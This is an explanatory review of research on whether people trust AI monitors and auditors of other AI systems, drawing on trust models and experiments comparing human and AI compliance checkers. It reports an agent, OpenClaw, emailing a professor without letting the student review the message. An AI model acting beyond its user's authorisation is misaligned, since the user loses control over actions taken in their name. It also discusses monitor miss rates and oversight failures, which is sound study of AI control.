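| Can it do the job? | **Ability:** it can work out which accounts the customer meant | **Functionality:** it has what the job needs, such as access to her message and the power to stop a transfer | **Performance:** it catches most bad transfers and seldom stops good ones |
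| How does it go about it? | **Integrity:** it keeps to rules that she finds acceptable | **Reliability:** it gives the same verdict on the same transfer every time | **Process:** its way of reaching a verdict suits the task, for example by ignoring the agent's excuses |
| Whom does it serve? | **Benevolence:** it wants her money to be safe for her sake | **Helpfulness:** it is useful to her, for example by explaining a block | **Purpose:** the bank installed it to protect her money |

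The top row hardly changes from one version to the next, but the other two rows do. If the bank's monitor stopped every transfer to a savings account at a rival bank, it would be perfectly reliable, but a customer who discovered the rule would still say the monitor lacked integrity. Replacing integrity with reliability leaves out whether the rules are acceptable, which matters for an overseer because its whole job is to apply rules that someone else wrote.

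The terms in the bottom row also differ in what people are judging. Benevolence would belong to the monitor itself, helpfulness is a feature of the product, and purpose belongs to the people who built or bought it. A customer could find the monitor helpful because it explains its blocks politely, but also suspect that the bank installed it mainly to avoid paying compensation. A survey question about helpfulness alone would miss that suspicion.

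### How people rate AI on these qualities

In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, Choung, David and Ross (2022) asked a representative sample of Americans such questions about smart technologies and found two groups of questions that people tended to answer alike, rather than three. One group concerned the values and ethics behind the technology, which they called human-like trust, and the other concerned whether it works competently. Trust in how well the technology works had the larger total effect on people's intention to use it.

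That study is dated, since it predates ChatGPT and was designed with consumer products such as voice assistants in mind. *More Capable, Less Benevolent*, another older survey, of 1,506 people, found the gap between capability and benevolence that its title describes. In both surveys, people judged AI that does something for its user, whereas an overseer acts on another system and most of the people it protects never use it.

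The relative importance of competence and character also depends on the system. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint on 20 AI systems in which both competence and morality were associated with trust, but competence mattered more for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Nobody appears to have tested which matters more for AI overseers. Competence seems likely to matter more for a monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting files, and morality for an auditor that decides whether a model deceives people, because that decision is closer to a moral judgement. If so, one survey question about "AI overseers" would mix two kinds of trust.

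AI agents make the difference between competence and character easier to see, because an agent can do a task well before anyone wants it done. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send emails. Each student gave it five everyday tasks and then rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales. In one task, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor without showing it to the student first.

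The students gave the email task 3.70 for success and 3.10 for trust, the lowest trust rating of the five tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65. When the agent identified which version of an assignment to submit, which the researchers had rated as a higher-stakes task, trust was 3.80 and the wish for approval was only 2.40. The student could check that answer before anything irreversible happened.

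All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". They interpret it as a complaint about authorisation, not quality, and link it to the distinction between ability and integrity.

The ratings only partly support this interpretation. The email task also had the lowest success rating (the others ranged from 4.30 to 4.80), so trust may have fallen partly because the email was worse. Each scale was a single question, and none measured integrity directly. The wish for approval is better evidence because it rose far more sharply than success fell. It also fits what the students wrote.

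The students in this study watched the agent themselves, without an AI overseer. Adding one changes what the qualities refer to. An agent shows integrity by staying within what the user authorised, while a monitor shows ability by noticing when the agent has gone too far. Anthropic's monitor is known to be weak at this. Even a monitor that judged consent perfectly might not satisfy these students. It would have let through the email that the student had asked the agent to send, although that student wanted a person to see it first.

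### Is it trust or only reliance?

Many philosophers think questionnaires like these rest on a mistake because, they argue, trust needs a party capable of goodwill, or at least of recognising and honouring a commitment. In this view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a shelf, which makes no promises, but talk of trusting it is "conceptual nonsense", a phrase Everett and colleagues quote from one critic.

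The original model partly supports this objection. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to parties that seem to act "with volition", meaning by their own choice. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is nobody to be vulnerable to. They add that weather forecasters don't change this, since forecasters only supply information about the risk. An AI auditor resembles the forecaster because it reports on the monitored system without controlling it. An AI monitor does more, since it can stop a payment, but unless it chooses in some meaningful sense, a customer who depends on it would still be taking a risk without trusting, as the farmer does.

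One reply is that the model requires only that the trusted party seem to have volition. People might treat an AI system as having intentions even if it has none, and researchers could then study their trust without settling what the system is. Everett and colleagues take this position. They cite a preprint whose participants thought that a person could sensibly speak of trusting an AI, but not the moon or a number. This is fairly weak evidence, because people don't assign tasks to the moon. People also say that they trust a ladder, though few of them think it has good intentions.

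Another reply is to drop goodwill from the definition of trust. Liao and Sundar describe a proposal by Jacovi and colleagues that trusting an AI system means expecting it to keep to some contract, such as treating people fairly or protecting their privacy. Trust is warranted if it depends on whether the system keeps to the contract. Researchers could test this by making the system better or worse at keeping to it and seeing whether people's trust changes accordingly. The proposal suits overseers, whose contract is often an explicit rule, such as the bank's rule about named accounts. The philosophers would still object that Jacovi and colleagues have carefully defined reliance rather than trust.

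Someone could also accept the objection and look for goodwill in the bank instead. The customer would then rely on the monitor and trust the bank, which has a will and can break promises. Everett and colleagues warn that calling an AI system trustworthy can shift responsibility from its developers to the system, and a bank might do this by telling customers to trust its monitor. Asking them to trust the bank helps avoid that problem. But trust in the bank cannot cover everything, because a monitor built on a language model has to interpret what each customer meant, and nobody at the bank has approved each interpretation in advance.

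The philosophers' objection weakens the evidence less than it seems to, because a customer can be willing to make herself vulnerable to a monitor whether it is a person or a machine. The objection does matter for benevolence. If a monitor cannot want anything, people who rate its benevolence are either mistaken about the machine or actually rating the company, and researchers would need to find out which. Whether people prefer an overseer that they think has no motives is a separate question.

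### What follows for an overseer

An AI overseer can affect the customer's decision to use the bank's agent before she has any opinion of the overseer. Controls reduce the risk people see, and Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when controls protect them. So learning that the agent is monitored might persuade a customer to use it even if she trusts it no more than before. The bank therefore couldn't conclude from the number of new users that trust in its agent had grown.

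A monitor may keep trust in the agent from growing. Mayer and colleagues argue that strong controls can inhibit trust because people attribute good behaviour to the controls. If the agent makes a hundred correct payments under a monitor, the customer can't tell whether it would have made them without one. She is now vulnerable to the monitor's failures instead, and under Mayer and colleagues' model, her trust in the monitor should develop as she sees its results.

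A bank customer sees few of a monitor's results, and the ones she sees are misleading. Suppose a bank's monitor had the same error rates as Anthropic's coding monitor, which wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions and misses 17% of overstepping ones. If it checked 10,000 transfers, each for a different customer, and 20 were unauthorised, it would stop about 17 of the 20 and let 3 through. It would also stop about 40 legitimate payments, so 40 of the 57 customers with a blocked payment would have good reason to be annoyed.

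If the bank replaced this monitor with one that never blocked anything, those 40 complaints would disappear. Seventeen more customers would lose money, but to everyone else the useless monitor would seem at least as good as the old one. The 20 unauthorised transfers are an invented figure and payments differ from code, so the exact numbers mean little. But the pattern holds wherever unauthorised actions are rare, because most customers then never experience the failures that matter most.

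The public has even less evidence for judging an AI auditor. If the auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be safe, or the auditor may have missed a problem. Outsiders might learn which is true only after an accident, and even then they could not always tell whether the auditor should have foreseen it.

The two parties in a workplace relationship get past its early stage by dealing with each other, but the public may never get past that stage with an overseer. People would then keep judging the overseer by their general readiness to trust and by what others tell them about its integrity. Everett and colleagues report that readiness to trust machines correlates only moderately with readiness to trust people (about 0.45 in England), so a survey about AI overseers would need to measure both.

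People would also judge by appearances. Liao and Sundar explain that those who lack the time or skill to examine a system fall back on rules of thumb, such as recognising a name. In a survey of 2,500 people about judging websites, they mentioned the site's look more often than any other feature. Websites are very different from AI monitors, but a customer reading a notice in her bank's app has little besides appearance to judge by. A well-known brand and a confident tone may increase her trust more than a lower rate of missed transfers would.

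Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how closely trust follows changes in a system's actual trustworthiness, and the public's trust in an overseer should have very little resolution. The monitor could improve or deteriorate for months without changing public opinion. A single publicised failure could then have a large effect, especially if the mistake looked elementary, because people quickly lose trust in algorithms that fail at tasks that seem easy. Taking money from an account that the customer never mentioned would probably look elementary to most people. Whether trust recovers after such a breach is a question for other research.

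Some people can see an overseer's failures. Anthropic's staff knew how many dangerous commands their monitor had missed in testing because they had planted the commands. A bank could test its monitor the same way, with planted transfers. Knowles and Richards, whose work Liao and Sundar discuss, argue that public trust in AI depends on documentation that auditors can examine, so that ordinary people don't have to understand each system. For a monitor, that would mean giving outsiders the results of the planted tests. The public might still pay little attention to the numbers, as in the election experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, so a bank might earn as much trust by publishing a poor result as a good one.

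## Do people accept an AI as a checker of rules as readily as a human?

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people resist leaving moral decisions to machines. The standard example is a driverless car that must choose whose life to risk in an accident. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, trace this resistance to several causes. People tend to see AI as a logical system that pursues the best outcome, but they think morality also requires compassion and a feel for the particular case. They want somebody to question and hold responsible if a decision goes wrong. And because moral dilemmas are rare, they may doubt that an AI has enough precedents to guide it.

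People show moderate resistance to AI in this role. In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023), 40% of a representative UK sample of 446 people found it unacceptable for an AI to score people's moral traits, and 26% found it acceptable. For non-moral traits, the figures were 35% and 29%. Much of the objection was therefore to a machine scoring people at all. Participants in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) rated an AI's conduct in a dilemma as less moral than a human's (53 versus 62), but no more wrong and no less permissible.

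An AI overseer often has a narrower job than these. People at the bank have already decided whether an agent may take money from an account the customer never named, and the bank's monitor only checks whether the agent follows their rule. Nyilasy and colleagues ran five experiments to find out whether people would accept an AI in this compliance role, or even prefer it to a human.

### One company, two checkers

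Participants in the first experiment read a short article about companies' environmental and social responsibilities. They then read about Company XYZ, which makes athletic shoes and wants to produce them ethically. Some participants read that a "self-learning" AI system called Evalu8 was responsible for checking the company's manufacturing everywhere it operates, while others read that one of the company's own executives had this job. Everyone also read that there was money to be made by being less strict. They then answered three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how willing they would be to buy the shoes.

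Nyilasy and colleagues tried to keep everything equal except whether the checker was an AI or a human. Both checkers had completed the same ethics training, and the same passage described their tasks. The AI was a single system, to match the single executive, and was called "self-learning" to give it some of the independence people assume a human has. Participants weren't told whether the checker behaved honestly, so they had to judge that for themselves. Each participant read about only one checker, which made it harder to guess that the experiment compared humans and machines.

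The AI had a name, Evalu8, but the executive did not. Nyilasy and colleagues consider this a cautious choice, because a name makes a machine seem more human and so should weaken any advantage it gains from being a machine. But the name also makes Evalu8 look like a product the company bought for this purpose, while an executive presumably has other work. Some participants may have been rewarding the company for its investment.

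### Shoes, milk and T-shirts

Nyilasy and colleagues recruited 300 US residents for the shoe experiment and left out those who had spent less than ten seconds on the article. Among the remaining 259, willingness to buy averaged 4.88 when the AI was the checker and 4.53 when the executive was.

The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the AI would be more willing to buy about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the checker made no difference. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 4% of experiments (p = 0.037). That is only slightly below the usual 5% threshold, so leaving out 41 people could have affected whether the result was statistically significant.

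The second experiment, with 396 students at an Australian university, supports the result. The company sold either milk or T-shirts. Many people know about sweatshops in the clothing trade, but few worry about the ethics of milk, so Nyilasy and colleagues could test whether the AI's advantage depended on a well-known risk. It did not, as willingness to buy was higher with the AI as checker for both milk (5.14 against 4.64) and T-shirts (4.86 against 4.48). The students' general attitudes to AI did not explain the difference.

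In this experiment, the company halted its operations whenever the checker flagged a problem, which could cost it money, so the checker resembles an AI monitor. Nyilasy and colleagues describe no such power for the shoe company's checker, which is closer to an AI auditor. The AI's lead was at least as large in the second experiment as in the first, although the Rutgers survey suggests that people would find a checker that can stop things harder to accept than one that only reports. The samples and products differed, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that people mind an AI more when it can interrupt the work.

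Many of the students may not have read closely. When Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants who the checker was, nearly everyone in the shoe experiment answered correctly, but the test statistic for the students implies that roughly a quarter of them got it wrong. Inattention usually shrinks the difference between groups, so the AI's lead may have been larger among students who did notice the checker.

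### An executive with a bonus

In both versions, the students also read that the executives' bonuses depended on the company's profits. An executive acting as the checker therefore had a conflict of interest, whereas Evalu8 had no bonus at stake.

Nyilasy and colleagues chose this setting because companies adopt ethical rules partly to guard against their own self-interest, and they wanted participants to have that danger in mind. Their experiments therefore fairly test whether people prefer an AI to an insider who gains from ignoring violations, but they are weak evidence about whether people prefer an AI to a human in general. An outside inspector on a fixed salary might have done as well as Evalu8, or better, since people in the survey experiment on audits of AI valued an outsider's audit above a company's audit of itself.

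An AI overseer should be compared with whichever of these humans is most like the person who would otherwise do the work. At a bank, that person would probably be a salaried compliance officer whose pay barely depends on whether one agent's transfers go through. At a young AI company, it might be an engineer who owns shares and wants the model released on time. The engineer is much more like the executive, so the AI's advantage in these experiments is more likely to apply at the AI company.

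Willingness to buy is also an odd measure of trust. Shoe buyers aren't vulnerable to the checker, because its failures would harm the factory workers. A bank customer's own savings depend on the checker, so she might be more demanding. A further experiment, set in a bank, also asked whether the checker's actions were appropriate, and participants again favored the AI. Willingness to buy does show whether customers would hold an AI checker against a company, and in these experiments they did not.

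In every scenario, the AI was checking a business run by people, so participants had no reason to wonder about shared blind spots or a shared developer, as they might if one AI were checking another. The size of the AI's advantage therefore can't be applied to AI overseers of other AI systems. The results do show that the subject of ethics alone doesn't put people off an AI checker, at least when humans have written the rules.

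### Asking people to compare

The fifth experiment removed several of these problems. Nyilasy and colleagues registered their plan in advance, dropped the word "executive" and the opening article, and named the human Everett. They asked each of 302 US residents to compare the two candidates directly. In the scenario, a clothing company wanted to treat workers fairly and avoid forced labour, although laxer standards would raise its profits. Participants moved a slider from 0 (full preference for the human) to 100 (full preference for the AI) to show whether Everett or Evalu8 would lead to more ethical outcomes in a particular role.

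In one group, the company had already committed to outside standards that spelled out how it could treat workers, and the role was to apply them consistently. In the other group, the company had no such standards yet, and the role was to decide what they should be. The average score was 46.89 for applying the standards and 34.47 for deciding on them.

The gap of about 12 points shows that the role matters. But 46.89 is still below 50, the point at which neither candidate is ahead. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

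38.38 / √153 ≈ 3.1

The score for applying rules is thus one standard error below the midpoint, which is well within the range of chance, while the score for deciding on rules is more than five standard errors below it. People clearly preferred a human to make rules but had no clear preference about who checks them. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude from the whole series that people evaluate AI more positively than humans in compliance roles, but people did not do so in the one experiment that asked them to compare the two.

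Although the average was near the middle, the standard deviation of 38 suggests that most people were not indifferent. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have had a standard deviation of about 29, so many of the actual answers must have been near the two ends. This means some people strongly favoured Evalu8 for the job and about as many strongly favoured Everett. A company that announced an AI checker could expect both reactions.

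People's general attitudes to AI predicted their answers better than the role did. Those attitudes were associated with about 17% of the variation in scores (a correlation of 0.41, squared), while the role accounted for about 3%. Describing an AI overseer as only a checker of rules may therefore help persuade people who are undecided, but is unlikely to persuade those who dislike AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choice. When the job was to apply someone else's rules consistently, 35% mentioned that an AI has no self-serving motives, compared with 18% when the job was to decide on the rules. Participants were more likely to say that moral questions need a human because they involve emotion and complexity when the job was to decide on the rules (52%) than when it was to apply them (33%).

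It's hard to say why the AI's lead disappeared, because several things changed at once. If the cause was the removal of the executive, the earlier lead was mostly a reaction to his conflict of interest. If the cause was the direct comparison, people may rate an AI checker favorably when they see it alone, and think about what they value in a human checker only when one is available. The slider question was also about ethical outcomes rather than shopping. Repeating the shoe experiment with a salaried inspector would help to separate these explanations.

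The difference between applying rules and deciding on them is also less clear for real AI overseers than in the experiment, because Anthropic's coding monitor has to interpret what users meant and Petri's judge model has to decide what counts as deception. Nyilasy and colleagues accept that compliance can involve discretion when rules are ambiguous. They add that an AI that began acting on unforeseen violations would be moving into moral decision-making, and that people might then reassess it. If so, people might approve less of a monitor that "checks the rules" once they learned how much it has to interpret.

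### Under the auditor's eye

Everyone in these experiments was an onlooker, but Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. algorithmic auditors*, studied people who were themselves subject to an audit. They gave 170 students in Germany a chance to lie for money, with either a human or an algorithm as the auditor.

Each student privately drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One student in each session would win €15 times the number they reported. The students didn't know that 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2. A winner who honestly reported a 2 would get €30, and one who falsely reported a 6 would get €90. After each session, the researchers counted the remaining cards to see what the students had drawn, and so could tell that every report above 2 was a lie.

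The winner then faced the auditor, which was either the experimenter, drawing numbered balls, or a computer algorithm. Suppose the student held a card with the number *a* and reported *r*. The auditor drew a number from 1 to 10 and looked at the card if the number was no higher than *r*, so the chance of a check was *r*/10. If the report was false, the auditor drew again, from 1 to *r*, and cut the prize if this number was higher than *a*. The chance of that was (*r* − *a*)/*r*. The overall chance of punishment was therefore

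*r*/10 × (*r* − *a*)/*r* = (*r* − *a*)/10

A student who held a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of punishment, which would leave a prize of €15, and a 60% chance of the full €90. That averages €60, twice the reward for honesty, so the biggest lie was the most profitable on average. Some students learned these rules before they reported. The others knew only that a human or an algorithm would decide whether to check the card and whether to cut the prize, although the procedure was the same.

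| Auditor | Students | Told a lie | Told the biggest lie | Average size of a lie | Would prefer a human auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules known | 48 | 48% | 13% | 2.3 | 65% |
| Algorithm, rules known | 41 | 49% | 10% | 2.4 | 44% |
| Human, rules hidden | 43 | 40% | 21% | 3.1 | 58% |
| Algorithm, rules hidden | 38 | 58% | 47% | 3.7 | 37% |

When students knew the rules, it made almost no difference whether an algorithm or a human applied them. When the rules were hidden, liars told bigger lies to the algorithm than to the human, but this result is based on only 39 liars and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The differences in how many students lied could easily be due to chance. Hiding the rules had a much clearer effect. Among liars who faced the algorithm, the average lie grew from 2.4 to 3.7.

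Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a person is more embarrassing than lying to a machine. On this account, students who know the rules weigh the odds, which are the same for both auditors, but embarrassment can matter more when the rules are hidden. They didn't measure embarrassment, so this is a guess.

After reporting, the students said whether they would prefer a human or a machine to audit them. Across the four groups, 88 chose a human and 82 a machine, though 150 of the 170 thought that humans make more mistakes and 162 thought that humans have more discretion. Many students therefore preferred a human auditor despite thinking that machines are more accurate. Some may have wanted the less accurate auditor, since a liar benefits from an auditor's mistakes.

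Students tended to prefer the kind of auditor they had been given. Of those with a human auditor, 62% preferred a human, and of those with an algorithm, 59% preferred an algorithm. Protte and Mir Djawadi think this may reflect people's tendency to favour what is already in place. The same tendency could make people more willing to accept AI monitors that are the default, as auto mode was for many users of Claude Code.

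We can learn little about trust in AI overseers from the students' lies, because the students giving their opinion were also the ones being watched. Unlike a bank customer, who wants the monitor to catch the agent, a student with a false report hopes the auditor will miss it. The auditor was also a simple algorithm rather than an AI, and a person still looked at the card. The finding about known rules applies better to AI overseers, since it concerns how people respond to a checker once they understand its procedure. OpenAI has published the rules for its coding monitor, but a bank customer who has never seen the bank's rules is in the same position as the students who had to guess.

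### A manager's verdict on an employee

Some checkers have to judge conduct that people disagree about. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025), in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*, used the case of an employee who refuses to help a colleague because that colleague has behaved selfishly towards others. Most participants rated the refusal as neither good nor bad. This made the case suitable for the study, because people with firm opinions would have accepted whichever verdict matched their own.

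In the first of two experiments, participants saw either a human or an AI manager call the refusal good or bad. The type of manager made no significant difference to whether participants accepted the verdict. With both types, they were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one.

In the second experiment in Yamamoto and Suzuki's *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants saw two opposing verdicts side by side, given by a human and an AI, two humans or two AIs. They preferred the AI's verdict only when the AI called the refusal good and the human called it bad. When the AI called it bad and the human called it good, they had no clear preference.

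The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to be endorsing retaliation, while an AI seems to be following a rule. They didn't measure what participants thought, and they offer this as only one possible explanation. The result could also be due to chance. Even if people had no preferences, four comparisons would produce at least one apparent preference about 19% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. The safer finding is that participants showed no general preference in either experiment.

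The person being monitored here was an employee, whose standing at work could suffer from a bad verdict. A monitored AI system has no reputation among colleagues to lose, so people might care less if it were judged harshly. They might still care if the verdict reflected on them, as it could on a programmer whose agent misbehaved while acting on her instructions.

People also care whether a verdict fits their politics. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, gave 804 participants stories in which an AI had found statistical irregularities that might reveal human prejudice. Each story had either a conservative or a liberal slant. Participants' trust in the AI, and their willingness to act on its verdict, depended partly on whether the story fitted their beliefs and partly on how they felt about AI in general. The AI in these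 stories was checking people, but readers would probably judge an AI auditor in much the same way if it reported that a chatbot was politically biased.

### Why the results differ

In every experiment on applying rules, people either favoured the AI checker, as in the shoe, milk and T-shirt scenarios, or were about evenly split, as in the direct comparison and among the students in Germany. The AI did best where the human checker was an executive with money at stake. People may judge an AI checker mainly by the human it would replace. This explanation fits the company experiments well, but nobody has tested it by varying the human checker.

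The results conflict more over moral judgement. Participants asked who should decide on a company's labour standards clearly favoured the human, as in the older research. But people accepted the AI as readily as the human for the manager's verdict on the employee, which was also a moral judgement with no settled rule to apply. Studies of courts also conflict. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes one experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters, and another in which participants thought a human judge fairer than a robot judge. Its own two experiments, with a total of more than 3,400 Japanese participants, found no preference for deferring to a human judge or an AI when people sentenced defendants in murder cases.

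The distinction between applying rules and making moral judgements therefore can't explain all the results. The studies also differ in what people were judging. The participants who favoured Everett as a maker of standards were filling a position, so they had to imagine everything the AI might later decide. Those who saw the manager's verdict were judging a single decision about a case they understood. It's easier to object to a series of unknown decisions than to one that looks reasonable.

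This explanation is speculative, but it would matter for AI overseers because people can be asked about them as a role or experience their individual decisions. A pollster who asks whether an AI should oversee AI is asking who should fill a role. The bank customer whose payment was blocked sees one decision and can judge whether it was right. She could object to an AI overseer in a survey and still be glad that the payment was blocked.

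## How far does acceptance rest on the belief that an AI has no motives of its own?

When Nyilasy and colleagues asked people to choose between a human and an AI to apply a company's labour standards, about a third mentioned that an AI has no self-serving motives. The researchers think this belief explains why people favoured the AI checker in their other experiments. If they are right, a developer could not win acceptance for an AI overseer just by making it more accurate. The developer could also lose that acceptance quickly, because people can change their minds about a machine's motives even if the machine stays the same.

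### How people guess at motives

Nobody can see a motive, so people guess at it from what someone did and what he stood to gain, and the guess affects how they judge the act. In the research that Nyilasy and colleagues review, people consider violence more permissible in self-defence than out of malice, and they think badly of someone who wants to hurt others even if he has hurt nobody.

Motives matter a good deal for anyone whose job is to report on others. Suppose a factory inspector whose bonus depends on the factory's profits reports no violations. A reader who trusts him learns that the factory is probably following the rules, but one who suspects him learns almost nothing, because he might have written the same report whatever he found. She doubts his integrity because she expects him to stop enforcing the rules once doing so costs him money. She may still think he is highly skilled,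 and that might worry her more than if he were clumsy, because he would know how to hide what he found.

People tend to assume that others act mostly for their own benefit, which psychologists call the norm of self-interest. A human checker can therefore attract suspicion before doing anything wrong, and scandals such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests give people some grounds for that suspicion.

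People hold conflicting ideas about machines. They readily attribute intentions to things that are not alive, and films such as *The Terminator* have made the scheming machine familiar. But people also know that a machine can't spend a bonus or enjoy a promotion. Nyilasy and colleagues expect the second idea to prevail when the job is to apply clear rules, which real overseers don't always have.

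### A bank and its checker

Nyilasy and colleagues tested their explanation with 299 US residents, who read about a consumer bank that paid its executives according to its profits. Participants were told that either an AI or a human was responsible for keeping the bank to its ethical rules. They rated how appropriate the checker's actions were and how willing they would be to bank there, which together formed one evaluation on a scale from 1 to 7. They then rated how strongly they suspected the checker of ulterior motives.

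Evaluations averaged 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the human. A randomly chosen person who had read about the AI would give a higher evaluation than one who had read about the human about 70% of the time, compared with 57% in the shoe experiment. Suspicion of ulterior motives averaged 3.02 for the AI and 4.36 for the human.

People did not treat the AI as free of motives, since its score of 3.02 is some way above the bottom of the scale, but they were less suspicious of it than of a human with a bonus. Their answers about the AI also varied more than their answers about the human. Judging by the spread, perhaps a quarter of them put the AI at or above the midpoint.

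### How much of the AI's lead comes from motives?

Nyilasy and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the AI's lead over the human is explained by people suspecting it less. The method estimates how much less people suspect the AI than the human, and how much the evaluation falls with each extra point of suspicion among people who read about the same checker. Multiplying the two numbers gives the indirect effect, which was 0.28 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.38).

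What share of the lead this represents depends on how the calculation coded the two checkers. If the human was 0 and the AI was 1, the indirect effect covers the whole distance between them, and its share is 0.28 / 1.03, or 27%. If the human was −1 and the AI was 1, the distance between them is two units, so the indirect effect has to be doubled:

2 × 0.28 / 1.03 ≈ 54%

Nyilasy and colleagues report a standard error of 0.05, which fits the second coding better. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives about 0.05 under that coding and about 0.08 under the first. So suspicion probably accounts for about half of the AI's lead. If so, each extra point of suspicion goes with an evaluation about 0.42 points lower, and the AI would still lead by almost half a point among people who suspected both checkers equally.

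Something other than motives must explain the rest. People may have thought the AI would check more cases or apply the rules more consistently, or they may have liked the bank for investing in new technology. An AI overseer could keep those advantages even if people began to doubt its motives.

The calculation also doesn't prove that suspicion caused any of the lead. Nyilasy and colleagues randomly assigned people to read about one checker or another, but could not randomly assign suspicion. Participants evaluated the bank before they answered the questions about motives, so someone who had just said she would happily bank there may have given the checker the benefit of the doubt to be consistent. A third factor could also have affected both answers. If people thought the AI was more competent, for instance, that better impression might have led them to evaluate it more highly and suspect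 it less. The result held when Nyilasy and colleagues controlled for people's familiarity with banking and liking for technology, but neither measures how competent the checker seemed.

In a later experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues tried changing people's suspicions to see whether their evaluations would change too, but the AI's lead did not shrink as they had predicted.

As in the earlier experiments, the human and AI checkers were both monitoring a business run by people, and only the human had a reason to overlook problems. When an AI monitors another AI, there may be no human checker with such a motive to compare it with.

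### Distrust of people as a source of trust in machines

If people accept AI partly because they distrust humans, AI should gain the most acceptance where humans seem least trustworthy. Castelo's *Perceived Corruption Reduces Algorithm Aversion* (2024) reports roughly this for decisions about who gets scarce resources. As Nyilasy and colleagues summarise it, people in more corrupt places lean towards algorithms because they expect algorithms to curb corrupt officials and get more done. Nyilasy and colleagues predict that AI checkers would be most welcome where corruption is on people's minds and conflicts of interest are routine, but they have not tested this across countries.

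*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports a series of experiments in which participants believed that an AI would allocate resources more impartially than a human, yet most still preferred the human. Their preference reversed only when the experiment drew attention to the human's possible bias. Belief in an AI's impartiality therefore seems to matter once people have a particular reason to doubt the person who would otherwise decide.

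This makes acceptance easy to manipulate. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making makes the use of AI seem less problematic* quotes a researcher who warns that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. A company could advertise an AI monitor the same way, by telling stories about careless or corrupt employees without giving figures on what the monitor misses.

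Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call the shift of trust from people to machines "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations in which someone might want guidance, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. For each, the students chose among an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. They favoured the chatbot for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot.

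Part of this result is almost automatic, because the students had to choose an adviser and those who distrusted all three kinds of human had only two machines left. The sample was also small for the statistical method, which fitted separate models for different situations and advisers. Asking for advice also differs from oversight, since nobody in the study was being watched.

By contrast, Everett and colleagues reported that when people rate humans and machines separately, those who readily trust other people also tend to trust machines. The two findings are compatible if distrust of humans makes AI the least bad option without improving people's opinion of it. Someone who picks an AI overseer for that reason accepts it but may not trust it, and would probably switch to an honest human if one became available.

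### When people distrust the machine

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* that people sometimes do expect bad treatment from a machine, although the experiments on company rules could suggest otherwise. They had 2,905 people play five short games for money. One player in each pair had support from ChatGPT, which sometimes made that player's decision. The player still kept the winnings, so ChatGPT was acting for a person with something to gain.

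In the trust game, the first player has 5 tokens and may send 2 of them to the second player. The 2 tokens triple to 6, and the second player can return any number of them. The first player gains only if more than 2 come back. The share of participants who sent the tokens was 74% when a human would decide how many to return and 62% when ChatGPT would decide.

The other games produced similar results. Participants cooperated less with ChatGPT (49% against 56%) in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if neither does. They also offered ChatGPT slightly smaller shares when dividing money. Earlier experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses from these choices.

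Suspicion of motives may be part of the explanation. Participants expected somewhat less kindness when ChatGPT made the other player's decision, and they later rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). But suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because the drop also appeared in a game where nobody had a reason to cheat. Both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. The share who chose the most popular planet was 69% with a human partner and 60% with ChatGPT. People probably found it harder to guess what ChatGPT would choose.

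Participants also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other player, so someone who withholds tokens from ChatGPT may be indifferent rather than suspicious. Dvorak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the causes, though they consider a general lack of trust the most natural first explanation.

Some of the distrust was justified, because ChatGPT returned little in the trust game, but people were too wary of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated. Participants could not have learned this during the experiment because they never saw the results of their decisions. ChatGPT's decisions came from an early 2023 version, and the public's expectations of AI may have changed since then.

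When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected many others to hand their decisions to ChatGPT. A bank that kept quiet about its AI monitor for this reason would go against the wish for disclosure in the Rutgers survey, and a customer who found out later would have a new reason to ask what the bank was hiding. Dvorak and colleagues recommend combining disclosure with measures that raise trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

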